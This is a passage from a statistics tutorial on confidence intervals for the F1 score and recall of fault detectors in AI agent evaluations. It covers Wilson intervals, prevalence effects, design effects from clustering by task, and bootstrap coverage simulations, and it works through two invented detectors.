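| Wilson, direct | 0.797 to 0.963 | 0.932 to 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson, converted from F* | 0.804 to 0.973 | 0.939 to 1 |
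| Bayesian, one imaginary case per cell | 0.791 to 0.955 | 0.912 to 0.996 |

Apart from the Wald interval, the methods differ by at most 0.028 at the lower end for either detector.

### Averages over several classes

Some detectors name the type of fault, so each fault type has its own F1 score. Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of these scores. Micro-averaged F1 is a single score calculated from the true positives, false positives and false negatives pooled across all fault types.

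Macro F1 and micro F1 can differ a lot. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, give an example with 100 cases in three classes, whose F1 scores are 0.308, 0.927 and 0.833. Macro F1 is 0.689, but micro F1 is higher, at 0.870, because the lowest-scoring class has only seven cases and hardly affects the pooled counts.

They also need different intervals. If every case has one true class and gets one label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Micro F1 then equals the proportion of all n cases labelled correctly, so a Wilson interval is valid. For 87 correct out of 100, it runs from 0.790 to 0.922. Micro F1 no longer equals that proportion if the evaluator leaves a class, such as "no fault", out of the pooling.

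Macro F1 is not a proportion, so Takahashi and colleagues use the delta method to get an interval of 0.562 to 0.817. Much of the width comes from the weak class, which has two true positives among 11 relevant cases. That class has an indirect Wilson interval of 0.098 to 0.646 and makes up a third of the average. A similar problem arises in any small suite that spreads its faults over many types.

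The choice of F1 average matters even for a detector with only two labels. Micro F1 over both classes equals accuracy, so a detector that never flags a fault can have a high micro F1 when faults are rare, even though its F1 for faults is 0.

### The mix of faulty and clean cases

Leaving out true negatives suits some applications better than others. *Selecting a classification performance measure (2024)* gives document search as a good fit. Hand and colleagues add fraud detection, but note that in medical diagnosis, correctly identifying healthy people can matter too.

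Clean cases still affect F1 through false alarms, and the size of the effect can be calculated. Let π be the share of cases that are faulty, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases that the detector flags. Then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)

For a detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, these formulas give:

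| Share of faulty cases | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect on real data. Their detector searched price records of stock-index futures for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and they could check every detection against official release dates. They ran it on three sets of time windows, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the windows contained a real announcement. The share of detections that were false was 0%, 9.0% and 81.7% respectively. Someone who averaged the precision from the first two sets would have expected 0.955 on the third, but it was 0.183.

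Any detector that flags something has a precision of 1 on a set with no clean cases. Huang and colleagues' detector had a scaling error that made it fire on about 36% of ordinary windows, but the error could not show up on the set made up entirely of announcements.

They argue that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from one set to another while precision does not. Their counts only partly support this, because recall was 0.90 on the set made up entirely of announcements but about 0.66 on the set with the fewest. Their formula predicted the low precision well, at 0.177, but it used the recall measured on that same set. With a recall of 0.90, it would have predicted about 0.23. That is still much closer to the measured precision than 0.955 is, so the mix of cases explains most of the drop. The study covers one type of detector on one financial instrument, and the size of the effect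 will differ elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues focus mainly on datasets made up of whatever a detector accepted, since nobody can identify the false detections from the dataset alone. Agent failures collected by running a detector over logs have this problem. Checking the flagged runs by hand would give the detector's precision but not its F1, because the collection doesn't include the failures the detector missed.

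The lower limit of 0.940 applies to populations with about the same share of faults as the suite. To estimate F1 for a different share, an evaluator needs recall and the false-alarm rate, and the estimate then depends heavily on the clean cases. If Detector B's false-alarm rate were at its 95% upper bound of 0.095, its F1 would be only about 0.18 when one run in 100 is faulty, even with perfect recall.

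## Why cases from the same task or run carry less information

The intervals for Detector A so far treat its cases as independent, but all five of its errors came from two of the twelve tasks. Errors are likely to cluster by task because a fault that the detector can't identify in one run may well recur in another run of the same task. A second miss on that task then adds little to what the evaluator learned from the first.

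### The design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster. At ρ = 0 the outcomes are uncorrelated, and at ρ = 1 every case in a cluster has the same outcome. For values in between, one miss makes another miss on the same task more likely. If the true recall is p, the chance of another miss rises from 1 − p to (1 − p) + ρp. With a recall of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.5, it rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

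To see the effect on the standard error, count each hit as 1 and each miss as 0. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and any two outcomes in the same cluster have covariance ρp(1 − p). In a cluster of m cases, each case has m − 1 partners, so the variance of the number of hits is:

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent cases would have only the first term. With C independent clusters there are n = Cm cases. Adding up the clusters' variances and dividing by n² gives:

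variance of p̂ = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the variance under clustering divided by the variance for the same number of independent cases. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. PlasmoGenEpi's tutorial *The Design Effect* points out that when ρ = 1, the design effect is m and the effective sample size is the number of clusters.

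Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, use this variance and estimate ρ by comparing the variation between clusters with the variation within them. For clusters of equal size, with x hits in total and x_c hits in cluster c, the estimate is:

B = (Σx_c²/m − x²/n) / (C − 1)

W = (x − Σx_c²/m) / (C(m − 1))

ρ̂ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

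Detector A scored 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 hits on its six faulty tasks. This gives B = 0.30 and W = 0.05, so ρ̂ is 0.5 and the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Its 30 faulty cases therefore carry about as much information on recall as 10 independent ones.

An ICC from so few clusters is a rough estimate. Saha and colleagues reanalysed a study of radiologists who used software to find polyps on scans of 25 patients, most of whom had one or two polyps. The formula above gave an ICC of 0.49, while maximum likelihood gave 0.34. With clusters this small, the two estimates led to nearly the same interval for the radiologists' recall. With five cases per cluster, these ICCs would give design effects of 3.0 and 2.4.

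Unequal cluster sizes increase the design effect. It is the average of 1 + (m − 1)ρ over all cases, where m is the size of each case's cluster, so large clusters count most. Suppose 30 faulty cases came from six tasks, with 25 from one task and one from each of the others. At ρ = 0.5 the design effect would be 11, compared with 3 if each task supplied five cases, and the pooled recall would be less precise than an estimate from three independent cases.

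### More tasks or more runs

A single cluster of m cases has an effective sample size of:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size rises towards its upper limit of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, runs of the same task therefore provide at most as much information as two independent cases, however many runs there are.

Miller reaches the same limit by splitting the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random variation in a model's answers to the same question. Running each question K times divides only the second part by K. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The choice of questions then accounts for a third of the variance, which is the same as an ICC of 1/3. Compared with one run per question, two runs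 reduce the variance of the overall score by a third and six runs reduce it by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so each question provides at most as much information as three independent answers.

When ρ is positive, spreading a fixed number of cases over more tasks always increases the effective sample size. The following table shows the effective sample size of 30 faulty cases.

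| Faulty tasks | Runs per task | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 21.4 | 15 |
| 15 | 2 | 25 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

Increasing the runs in the second row from five to 50 would raise the number of cases to 300, but at ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size would rise only from 10 to 11.8.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they randomise whole hospitals instead of patients. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues, 2017) shows that the minimum number of clusters is the required number of independent cases multiplied by the ICC. In its example, a trial of a rapid test for an infection during labour would need 228 women per arm if it randomised them individually. The estimated ICC was only 0.03, but the trial would still need at least seven hospitals per arm. With seven, each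 hospital would have to recruit 1,383 women, for a total of 19,362 across both arms. With nine hospitals per arm the total falls to 1,854, and with 15 it falls to 840.

The same calculation applies to a detector suite. Claiming a recall of at least 0.95 requires the equivalent of 59 independent faulty cases. If ρ is 0.5, 29 tasks are not enough, however many runs each has. Thirty tasks would need 59 runs each, or 1,770 cases, while 40 tasks would need three runs each, or 120 cases.

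Hemming and colleagues found that 1/ρ, which some researchers use as a rule for cluster size, does not reliably identify the point where more cases stop helping. When ρ is small, a cluster of that size provides only slightly more than half the information that even a very large cluster could. Comparing the cost of a new task with the cost of another run is a better guide. Extra runs make sense when writing a task is expensive and a program supplies the labels, but the gain soon levels off.

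### A Wilson interval for clustered cases

The cluster-adjusted Wilson interval keeps the observed proportion and replaces n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, n_e:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n_e

For Detector A's recall, p̂ is 0.9 and n_e is 10, so the interval is 0.596 to 0.982. The interval for 30 independent cases was 0.744 to 0.965.

An evaluator can also find n_e without estimating an ICC. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* defines it as p̂(1 − p̂) divided by an estimate of the variance that allows for clustering. One such estimate is the sum of (x_c − mp̂)² over all clusters, multiplied by C/(C − 1) and divided by n², where x_c is the number of hits in a cluster and mp̂ is the number expected at the overall rate. For Detector A's recall, this estimate is 0.01, so the effective sample size is 0.09/0.01 = 9, close to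 the 10 from the ICC.

According to the same note, the Wilson interval keeps its advantage over the Wald interval under clustering because its test usually divides by a less variable standard error. The Wald test's standard error varies from sample to sample, often considerably when the rate is near 1. With independent cases, the Wilson test's standard error depends only on the candidate rate, so it does not vary. Under clustering it does vary, because n_e is an estimate.

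Estimating the variance from only a few clusters adds uncertainty that the formula above leaves out. Statisticians usually allow for this by replacing the normal quantile z with a quantile of the t distribution, which has heavier tails. The degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus the number of strata. Strata are groups, such as faulty and clean tasks, that the suite's author samples separately.

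Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed a simple way to modify binomial intervals for survey data. SAS's *Confidence Limits for Proportions*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives the correction for few clusters that goes with it:

n_e* = n_e × (t_{n−1} / t_d)²

Here t_{n−1} and t_d are the t quantiles for n − 1 and d degrees of freedom, where d depends on the number of clusters. With few clusters, t_d is larger than t_{n−1}, so the effective sample size falls. Detector A has six faulty tasks, so d is 5, t_{n−1} is 2.05 and t_d is 2.57. The effective sample size falls from 10 to 6.3. The interval for recall widens to [0.511, 0.987], so the data are compatible with a detector that misses nearly half of all faults.

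*Evaluating Confidence Interval Methods for Binomial Proportions in Clustered Surveys* (Dean and Pagano, 2015) suggests a slightly stricter version with z instead of t_{n−1} in the numerator. Wilson limits depend on z and the sample size only through z²/n, so this is the same as leaving n_e unchanged and replacing z with t_d in the Wilson formula. SAS offers both corrections, but its survey procedure computes a Wald interval by default.

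### The clustered variance of F1

For F1, the number of relevant cases differs between clusters, and a single ICC cannot describe both misses and false alarms. It is easier to work with the variance directly. F1 is a ratio of two sums over clusters. For each cluster c, let S_c be 2TP and T_c be 2TP + FP + FN, both counted within that cluster. Then the observed score is F̂ = ΣS_c / ΣT_c. Subtracting the true F1, written F, gives:

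F̂ − F = Σ(S_c − F × T_c) / ΣT_c

Each term in the numerator is a cluster's residual, 2TP − F(2TP + FP + FN). It is positive if the cluster has fewer errors than its share and negative if it has more. The residuals of different clusters are independent and average zero over repeated samples, so the squared residuals estimate the variance of their sum. Treating the denominator as fixed, which is the delta-method approximation, and replacing F with F̂ gives:

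variance of F̂ ≈ C/(C − 1) × Σ(residual²) / (ΣT_c)²

The factor C/(C − 1) corrects for using the same data to calculate F̂. Survey statisticians have long used this form for ratios. For example, *Industrial processing of Ecuadorian household food acquisitions according to NOVA* adds up residuals of the same kind within each sampling unit. That survey has 3,425 sampling units, compared with twelve tasks in the invented suite.

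Detector A's F1 is 54/59, and its residuals are:

| Tasks | 2TP | 2TP + FP + FN | Residual per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five faulty tasks, every case flagged | 10 | 10 | 0.85 |
| One faulty task, three misses | 4 | 7 | −2.41 |
| Five clean tasks, no case flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One clean task, two false alarms | 0 | 2 | −1.83 |

The squared residuals add up to 12.73. Multiplying by 12/11 and dividing by 59² gives a variance of 0.0040 and a standard error of 0.063. The standard error was 0.038 when we assumed independent cases, so the design effect is about 2.8.

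If Detector A had made the same five errors in five different tasks, its confusion matrix and F1 would be unchanged, but the clustered standard error would be 0.035. This is slightly less than for independent cases, because spreading errors evenly makes the clusters look more alike than chance would. The estimated effective sample size then exceeds the actual number of cases. By default, SAS caps it at that number, following Korn and Graubard's recommendation. Because the same confusion matrix can give different clustered standard errors, a reader also needs the counts for each task to calculate a clustered interval.

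A Wald interval with the standard error of 0.063 would run from 0.791 to 1.039, again extending past 1. The indirect Wilson method avoids this. The residuals for F* are proportional to those for F1, so both have the same design effect. Dividing the 32 relevant cases by the design effect of 2.8 gives an effective number of 11.4. The Wilson interval for an F* of 0.844 with 11.4 cases is 0.556 to 0.959, which converts to 0.714 to 0.979 for F1.

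| Treatment of Detector A's cases | Effective relevant cases | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32 | 0.811 to 0.964 |
| Clustered by task | 11.4 | 0.714 to 0.979 |
| Clustered, with the Korn-Graubard correction | 9.8 | 0.694 to 0.981 |
| Clustered, with the Dean-Pagano correction | 9.1 | 0.683 to 0.982 |

The corrections in the table use 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of tasks. This is generous, because five clean tasks have no relevant cases and contribute nothing to the estimate. Counting only the seven contributing tasks leaves six degrees of freedom and lowers the lower limit with the Korn-Graubard correction to 0.66. The variance estimate also depends heavily on the two tasks with errors, which account for 72% of the sum of squared residuals.

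The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula. It draws twelve tasks at random, with replacement, from the suite's twelve, keeps all five cases of each, and recalculates F1. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows for it with more complicated measures, and F1 is one of these. In a suite this small, however, about 11% of the resamples contain neither of the two tasks with errors and so have an F1 of 1. The middle 95% of the results therefore extends up to 1, although Detector A made five errors.

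### Steps, runs, tasks and templates

Clusters in agent evaluations are often nested. A run contains steps, a task has several runs, and a suite's author may have generated many tasks from one template by changing names and numbers. A detector that labels every step of a 40-step run produces 40 cases, all from the same run.

Grouping cases by task also allows for any correlation within runs, because the calculation sums the residuals of all cases in a task before squaring. Clustering by run, however, does not allow for correlation between runs of the same task. In the invented suite each run yields one case, so clustering by run would give the same standard error as treating all cases as independent, and would not reflect that the errors came from two tasks.

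A sensible rule, which Miller's clustered standard errors follow, is to cluster at the level where the suite's author made independent draws. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the passage is the cluster because the author selects passages and the questions come with them. By the same reasoning, an author who wrote twelve separate tasks and ran each five times should cluster by task, and one who wrote four templates and generated three tasks from each should cluster by template.

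Clustering at a higher level leaves fewer clusters, which makes the standard error estimate unstable. Suppose the twelve invented tasks came from four templates. If both tasks with errors shared a template, the standard error could be 0.097. If they came from different templates, it could be 0.052, lower than the 0.063 from clustering by task. Four clusters are too few to tell which value is closer to the truth, so a lower standard error at the template level is not evidence that templates do not matter. With three degrees of freedom, the t quantile is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so even the smaller standard error gives a wide interval.

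A group of similar cases can be a stratum or a cluster, depending on what the study is meant to estimate. The traces in Zhang and colleagues' study come from five agent systems. If the goal is to measure how well a detector works on those five alone, the systems are strata, because a repeat of the study would include the same five. If they are meant to represent agent systems in general, they are clusters, and five clusters give very little information about how much systems differ.

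### Crossed clusters

Cases can belong to two kinds of cluster at once, with neither kind nested in the other. Zhang and colleagues' 250 faulty traces pair each of 25 inputs with each of ten fault types, so each trace shares its input with nine others and its fault type with 24 others. Translated benchmarks have the same structure, because each question appears in every language.

Clustering by input and clustering by fault type can give very different standard errors. If a detector catches nine of the ten fault types every time and always misses the tenth, its recall is 0.9, and treating the 250 traces as independent gives a standard error of 0.019. Clustering by input gives a standard error of zero, because every input has nine hits and one miss. Clustering by fault type gives 0.100, because nine clusters contain only hits and one contains only misses.

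Both results can be correct, but they apply to different claims. On new inputs with the same ten fault types in equal numbers, this detector would again have a recall of 0.9. Its recall on new fault types is very uncertain, since ten types are a small sample and it missed every fault of one type.

To allow for both kinds of cluster, an evaluator can add the two variances and subtract the variance for independent cases, which both include. This gives a standard error of 0.098 here. The calculation only makes sense if both the inputs and the fault types represent a wider population. It also needs enough clusters of each kind, and there are only ten fault types.

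### A sample of tasks or a fixed suite

Clustering by task assumes that another suite would contain different tasks, drawn from a population like Miller's. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) describes a related view, common among survey practitioners, that the population is fixed and all randomness comes from the sampling. On either view, how the cases entered the suite determines the standard error.

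If the tasks are fixed, only the runs are random, so the variance should use each case's deviation from its own task's average. Only two of Detector A's tasks have mixed outcomes, so only those two contribute to the variance, and the standard error of F1 is about 0.029. This estimate is probably too low, because a task with five hits out of five may still produce a miss on the next run.

The standard error for Detector A is therefore 0.029 for new runs of the same tasks and 0.063 for new tasks. Treating the cases as independent gives 0.038, which is too high for new runs and too low for new tasks. Random variation between runs accounts for about a fifth of the variance for new tasks, so even unlimited runs of the same twelve tasks would reduce the standard error only from 0.063 to about 0.056.

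The two views can lead to different conclusions about whether Detector B is better than Detector A. Both detectors labelled the same cases, so the comparison can use Miller's paired method, which calculates residuals for the difference between the two scores. Detector B's residuals are all zero, so the standard error of the difference is the same as for Detector A alone. The F1 difference of 0.085 is 2.9 standard errors on the fixed suite, which supports the claim that Detector B does better on these twelve tasks. For new tasks it is only 1.3 standard errors, too few to claim that Detector B is better in general. These ratios are rough because they rely on a normal approximation with few clusters and assume that Detector B's standard error is really zero.

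A third claim is about the detector's F1 on traces already collected. If the detector always gives the same label to the same trace, this F1 can be calculated exactly and needs no confidence interval. The score is uncertain only as a prediction of performance on other runs or tasks.

### When there are no errors to estimate from

Detector B's observed F1 is 1, but its true F1 is unknown, and no method can estimate the effect of clustering from its results. In each faulty task, 2TP and 2TP + FP + FN are both 10, and in each clean task both are 0. Every residual is therefore 0, and so is the clustered standard error. The effective sample size, p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the variance, is 0/0, which is undefined.

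The ICC is also undefined. With five hits in each of the six faulty tasks, the variation between tasks and the variation within them are both zero, so the formula for ρ̂ gives zero divided by zero. Maximum likelihood can't estimate the ICC either. Saha and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, which lets recall differ from task to task. On perfect data, its likelihood is highest at an average recall of 1, where it is the same for every ICC, so the data are equally consistent with 30 independent successes and with six successes that each repeat five times.

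The cluster bootstrap fails the same way as the ordinary bootstrap, returning an interval of 1 to 1. About one resample in 4,000 contains only clean tasks, so its F1 is undefined.

Standard software has the same problem. R Documentation's *Confidence intervals for proportions*, the manual page for a widely used survey function, warns that none of the function's methods work when the observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1. Franco and colleagues excluded samples with zero estimated variance from their simulations, so their results do not apply to a detector with a perfect score.

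Some fixes produce an interval without solving the problem. Dean and Pagano extend the practice of capping the effective sample size so that it covers samples with a standard error of zero. If the cap is the actual number of cases, Detector B gets the same interval as it would if the cases were independent, with a lower limit of 0.940 for F1. That interval rests on the most optimistic assumption about clustering, which nothing in the data supports.

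Adding imaginary cases does not help either. Saha and colleagues tested intervals that add two hits and two misses to the overall proportion before calculating the clusters' residuals. For Detector B's recall, this gives a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.043 from the usual formula for independent cases at the same adjusted proportion, so adjusting for clustering makes the result look more certain. All six residuals are equal, so they reflect only the imaginary cases and contain no information about how tasks differ.

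Nearly perfect scores have a similar problem. If a detector misses exactly one case, the formula gives an ICC of zero for any number of equal-sized clusters, because there is no second miss to compare with the first. With two misses in the 30 faulty cases, the estimate is 0.25 if both fall in the same task and −0.04 if they fall in different tasks. The estimated design effect can therefore be 2 or below 1, depending on which task a single miss falls in.

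The value of ρ for Detector B has to come from a source other than its own results. Depending on that value, the lower Wilson limit for the detector's recall can be anywhere from 0.610, the limit for six cases, to 0.886, the limit for 30.

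## What simulation studies show about coverage

The Wilson intervals for F1 and the adjustments for clustering are approximations, and they are least certain to be accurate in small samples. Simulations can test their coverage, but only under the conditions simulated. A method with good coverage at a true F1 of 0.8 may have poor coverage at 0.99, and one with good coverage for 50 clusters may have poor coverage for six.

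### F1 with independent cases

Lam and colleagues tested their two Wilson methods against the Wald and Clopper-Pearson intervals. They combined six sample sizes, from 25 to 5,000 cases, with three scenarios. They drew a million samples for each of the 18 combinations, so chance affects the coverage figures only in the fourth decimal place. Precision was 80% in all three scenarios. Recall was 80% in two of them, which gives a true F1 of 0.8, and 20% in the other, which gives 0.32.

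The following table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in the two smallest samples.

| Share of positive cases | True F1 | Cases | Wald | Wilson, direct | Wilson, indirect | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 25 | 0.905 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 50 | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 25 | 0.929 | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.971 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 50 | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
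| 80% | 0.32 | 25 | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.973 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 50 | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.969 |

Coverage for both Wilson methods stays within half a percentage point of 95%. With 25 cases, half of them positive, the indirect method's intervals are also narrower on average (0.328) than Wald (0.343) and Clopper-Pearson (0.382) intervals. In 23% of those samples, the Wald interval extends above 1. With 500 or more cases, the choice of method makes little difference.

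However, the study did not test saturated suites. Its F1 scores of 0.32 to 0.8 correspond to F* values of 0.19 to 0.667, and Wilson intervals work well for any proportion in that range. At an F1 of 0.8, with 25 cases, half of them positive, an average sample has 15 relevant cases and five errors, and only 0.4% of samples have a perfect score. In contrast, a detector that is wrong on 1% of cases gets a perfect score on 60 independent cases 55% of the time. For such a detector, the exact coverage of the Wilson interval for a proportion, which dips when the proportion is near 1, is a better guide than this simulation.

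In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommended Bayesian intervals for F1 and tested their coverage in simulations. They drew 100 sets of true probabilities for the four cells of the confusion matrix and generated 200 datasets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases. The Bayesian intervals had close to the nominal coverage at every size, while the bootstrap intervals' coverage was consistently too low.

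This is weaker support for the Bayesian method than it appears, because the true probabilities came from the prior that the method uses. In that case, a 95% credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have 95% coverage on average, at any sample size. The prior also produces mostly poor detectors. Half of them have a true F1 below about 0.45, and only about 3% have one above 0.9. The average is therefore almost no guide to coverage for the detectors that agent evaluators report.

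### Bootstraps and imaginary cases

The percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores as its interval. Anglin found that for a true recall of 0.95 and 10 faulty cases, the bootstrap interval's coverage was 0.38, slightly worse than the Wald interval's 0.40. A detector with that recall finds all 10 faults in 60% of samples, and both intervals then contain only 1.0 and miss the true recall.

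Anglin's F1 simulation resembles agent suites more closely than Lam and colleagues' does. True precision and recall each took six values from 0.50 to 0.95, and sample sizes ran from 30 to 500, with 1,000 samples for each combination. Only 10% of cases were positive, so samples of 30 averaged three positives and samples of 100 averaged ten. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached 0.90 coverage in samples of 30 to 100, and its coverage was often still below 0.95 in samples of 100 to 300.

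Coverage was almost always at or above 95% with Anglin's remedy, which adds one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix. The published figures average over ranges of sample sizes, which can hide dips at particular sizes, and they do not include the widths of the F1 intervals. Width matters because the imaginary cases make up a large share of the smallest samples. If a detector finds three faults out of three and raises no false alarms, the enlarged sample has four true positives, one false positive and one false negative. Half of the cases that count toward F1 are imaginary, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.8.

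For Detector B, with 30 real relevant cases, the method gives an F1 interval of about 0.92 to 1, which is more cautious than the Wilson interval, which starts at 0.940. For recall alone, the method adds just one hit and one miss and is less cautious than Wilson. With 30 hits out of 30, its lower limit is 0.906, compared with Wilson's 0.886. A detector with a true recall of 0.90 gets a perfect score on 30 cases 4.2% of the time, and each time the whole interval is above the true recall. Total coverage is still about 95% because the interval is seldom too low. Good overall coverage can therefore hide intervals that are too high when a detector makes no errors, as it does for some of the one-sided bounds.

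Adding more imaginary cases does not make an interval safer. Anglin found that intervals computed with two added hits and two added misses often ended below the true rate when the proportion was high. Anglin reports coverage as low as 0.25, but this is probably a misprint. A direct calculation for 15 cases and a true rate of 0.95 gives coverage of 0.83.

Another variant, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, adjusts which percentiles of the resampled scores serve as limits. The adjustment depends on how many resampled scores fall below the observed score and on how skewed the score's distribution is, estimated by leaving out one case at a time. For proportions, Anglin found BCa better than the percentile bootstrap but still unreliable with fewer than 50 cases at a true rate of 0.9, and with fewer than 75 at 0.95.

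André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the same bootstraps on data modelled on real classifiers. They fitted a smooth distribution to the raw outputs of each of 19 trained models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew up to 10,000 samples of each size from it, starting at 10 images. In small samples, BCa had better coverage than the percentile bootstrap for F1. It had worse coverage for accuracy with 10 images, where the median was 88% for BCa, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and close to 95% for the Wilson interval. Above about 25 images, the Wilson interval's advantage for accuracy was too small to matter.

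The study applied the Wilson interval only to accuracy, so it does not compare that interval with the bootstraps for F1. It does show that scores averaged over classes need more data than pooled scores. Accuracy, which pools all cases, needed about 50 images for the percentile bootstrap to reach 94% coverage. Balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the recall for each class, needed about three times as many. Macro-averaged F1 also needed more images than micro-averaged F1 to reach good coverage. Evaluating a detector that names fault types with macro F1 therefore requires a larger suite than evaluating one with a single pooled score.

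Unbalanced datasets caused most of the severe failures. With 50 images, every case of unusually low coverage for accuracy came from an unbalanced dataset. Many agent suites are also unbalanced, either because faults are rare or because the suite's author planted a fault in nearly every run.

Like the percentile bootstrap, BCa fails after a perfect score. Leaving out any one case still gives a score of 1, so the formula for skewness becomes zero divided by zero. André and colleagues found a similar breakdown for the median, which often does not change when one case is removed. They also warn that coverage can make a zero-width interval look good. If a model's true score were exactly 1, the interval from 1 to 1 would always contain it, but would not reflect the uncertainty of anyone who did not know the true score.

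### Clustered proportions

The simulations so far assume independent cases. Anglin's second set drops that assumption, but it covers a proportion such as recall, not F1. Anglin created a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each and gave each person a different chance of correct classification, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the ICC about 0.11. Anglin then drew 1,000 samples for each number of people, which ranged from 5 to 50, with an average of either three or 30 texts per person. In an agent suite, the people would be tasks and the texts would be runs.

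With 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.11, or about 4.2, so these intervals are about half as wide as they should be, and their predicted coverage under a normal approximation is 66%. With three texts per person, the design effect is only 1.2 and the predicted coverage is 92%, which is what Anglin found for a bootstrap that ignored clustering.

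The following table shows coverage for 20 people with about 30 texts each. Both bootstraps include an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect text.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size only | 0.930 |
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 0.947 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.917 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 0.947 |

Using the effective sample size alone was not enough, because the ICC is estimated from few clusters. Anglin allowed for this with the Dean-Pagano degrees-of-freedom correction, which reduces the effective sample size by a further 12% with 20 people and by half with five. Wilson intervals with both adjustments also had approximately correct coverage in all conditions. With three texts per person, omitting the degrees-of-freedom correction made little difference to the Agresti-Coull interval, but it noticeably reduced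 the Wilson interval's coverage when there were few people.

Like the cluster bootstrap, the hierarchical bootstrap resamples people, but it then also resamples each selected person's texts. Its intervals are wider because the differences between people's observed scores already include the random variation in their texts, and resampling the texts adds most of that variation again. With three texts per person, the extra step increases the variance by nearly half, which is why Anglin found the hierarchical bootstrap too conservative there and preferred the cluster bootstrap. With 30 texts per person, it increases the variance by about a fifth.

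For 20 people with 30 texts each, the hierarchical bootstrap happens to widen intervals by about the amount needed to correct for having only 20 clusters. Before the imaginary person is added, its intervals are about 7% wider than those from a normal approximation with the true variance, and the t quantile for 20 clusters is also 7% larger than the normal one. This match depends on the ICC and the number of runs. In a suite of twelve tasks with five runs each and an ICC of 0.5, the hierarchical bootstrap would widen the interval by only about 2.5%, while the correction for twelve clusters is 12%. If every run of a task has the same outcome, the hierarchical and cluster bootstraps are identical. Anglin's preference for the hierarchical bootstrap with many texts per person therefore does not automatically extend to suites with few tasks and strong clustering.

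For F1, Anglin proposed adding an imaginary person with one case in each cell of the confusion matrix, but did not test this version on nested data. Applied to Detector B with the cluster bootstrap, using an imaginary task instead of a person, this method gives a lower limit of about 0.86, well below the 0.940 for independent cases but above the 0.757 for six independent relevant cases. All of the interval's width comes from the imaginary task, so the width would be the same whether the real runs of a task were independent or copies of each other.

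Even at a mean of 0.9, about 24% of the smallest nested samples (five people with three texts each) contain no errors. The ICC cannot be estimated in those samples, so the coverage of the adjusted intervals in that part of the simulation depends on how the code handled them, which Anglin does not explain.

Anglin also drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, without first selecting people. Unadjusted intervals then had about 95% coverage across a range of ICCs. Texts had authors in both designs, so clustering mattered because people were selected first. Similarly, an evaluator who draws individual runs at random from a large log can treat them as nearly independent, even if a few share a task.

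Franco and colleagues simulated clustered survey samples and found that every interval they tested had too little coverage when they used a simple design-based estimate of the design effect, calculated from the sample's own variation without a statistical model. Using the Wilson formula for an adjusted interval does not correct a bad estimate of the effective sample size. Anglin's encouraging results come from one true rate and one level of clustering, so they do not show that the same adjustment would work at a recall of 0.98 or an ICC of 0.5.

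### The case against clustered standard errors

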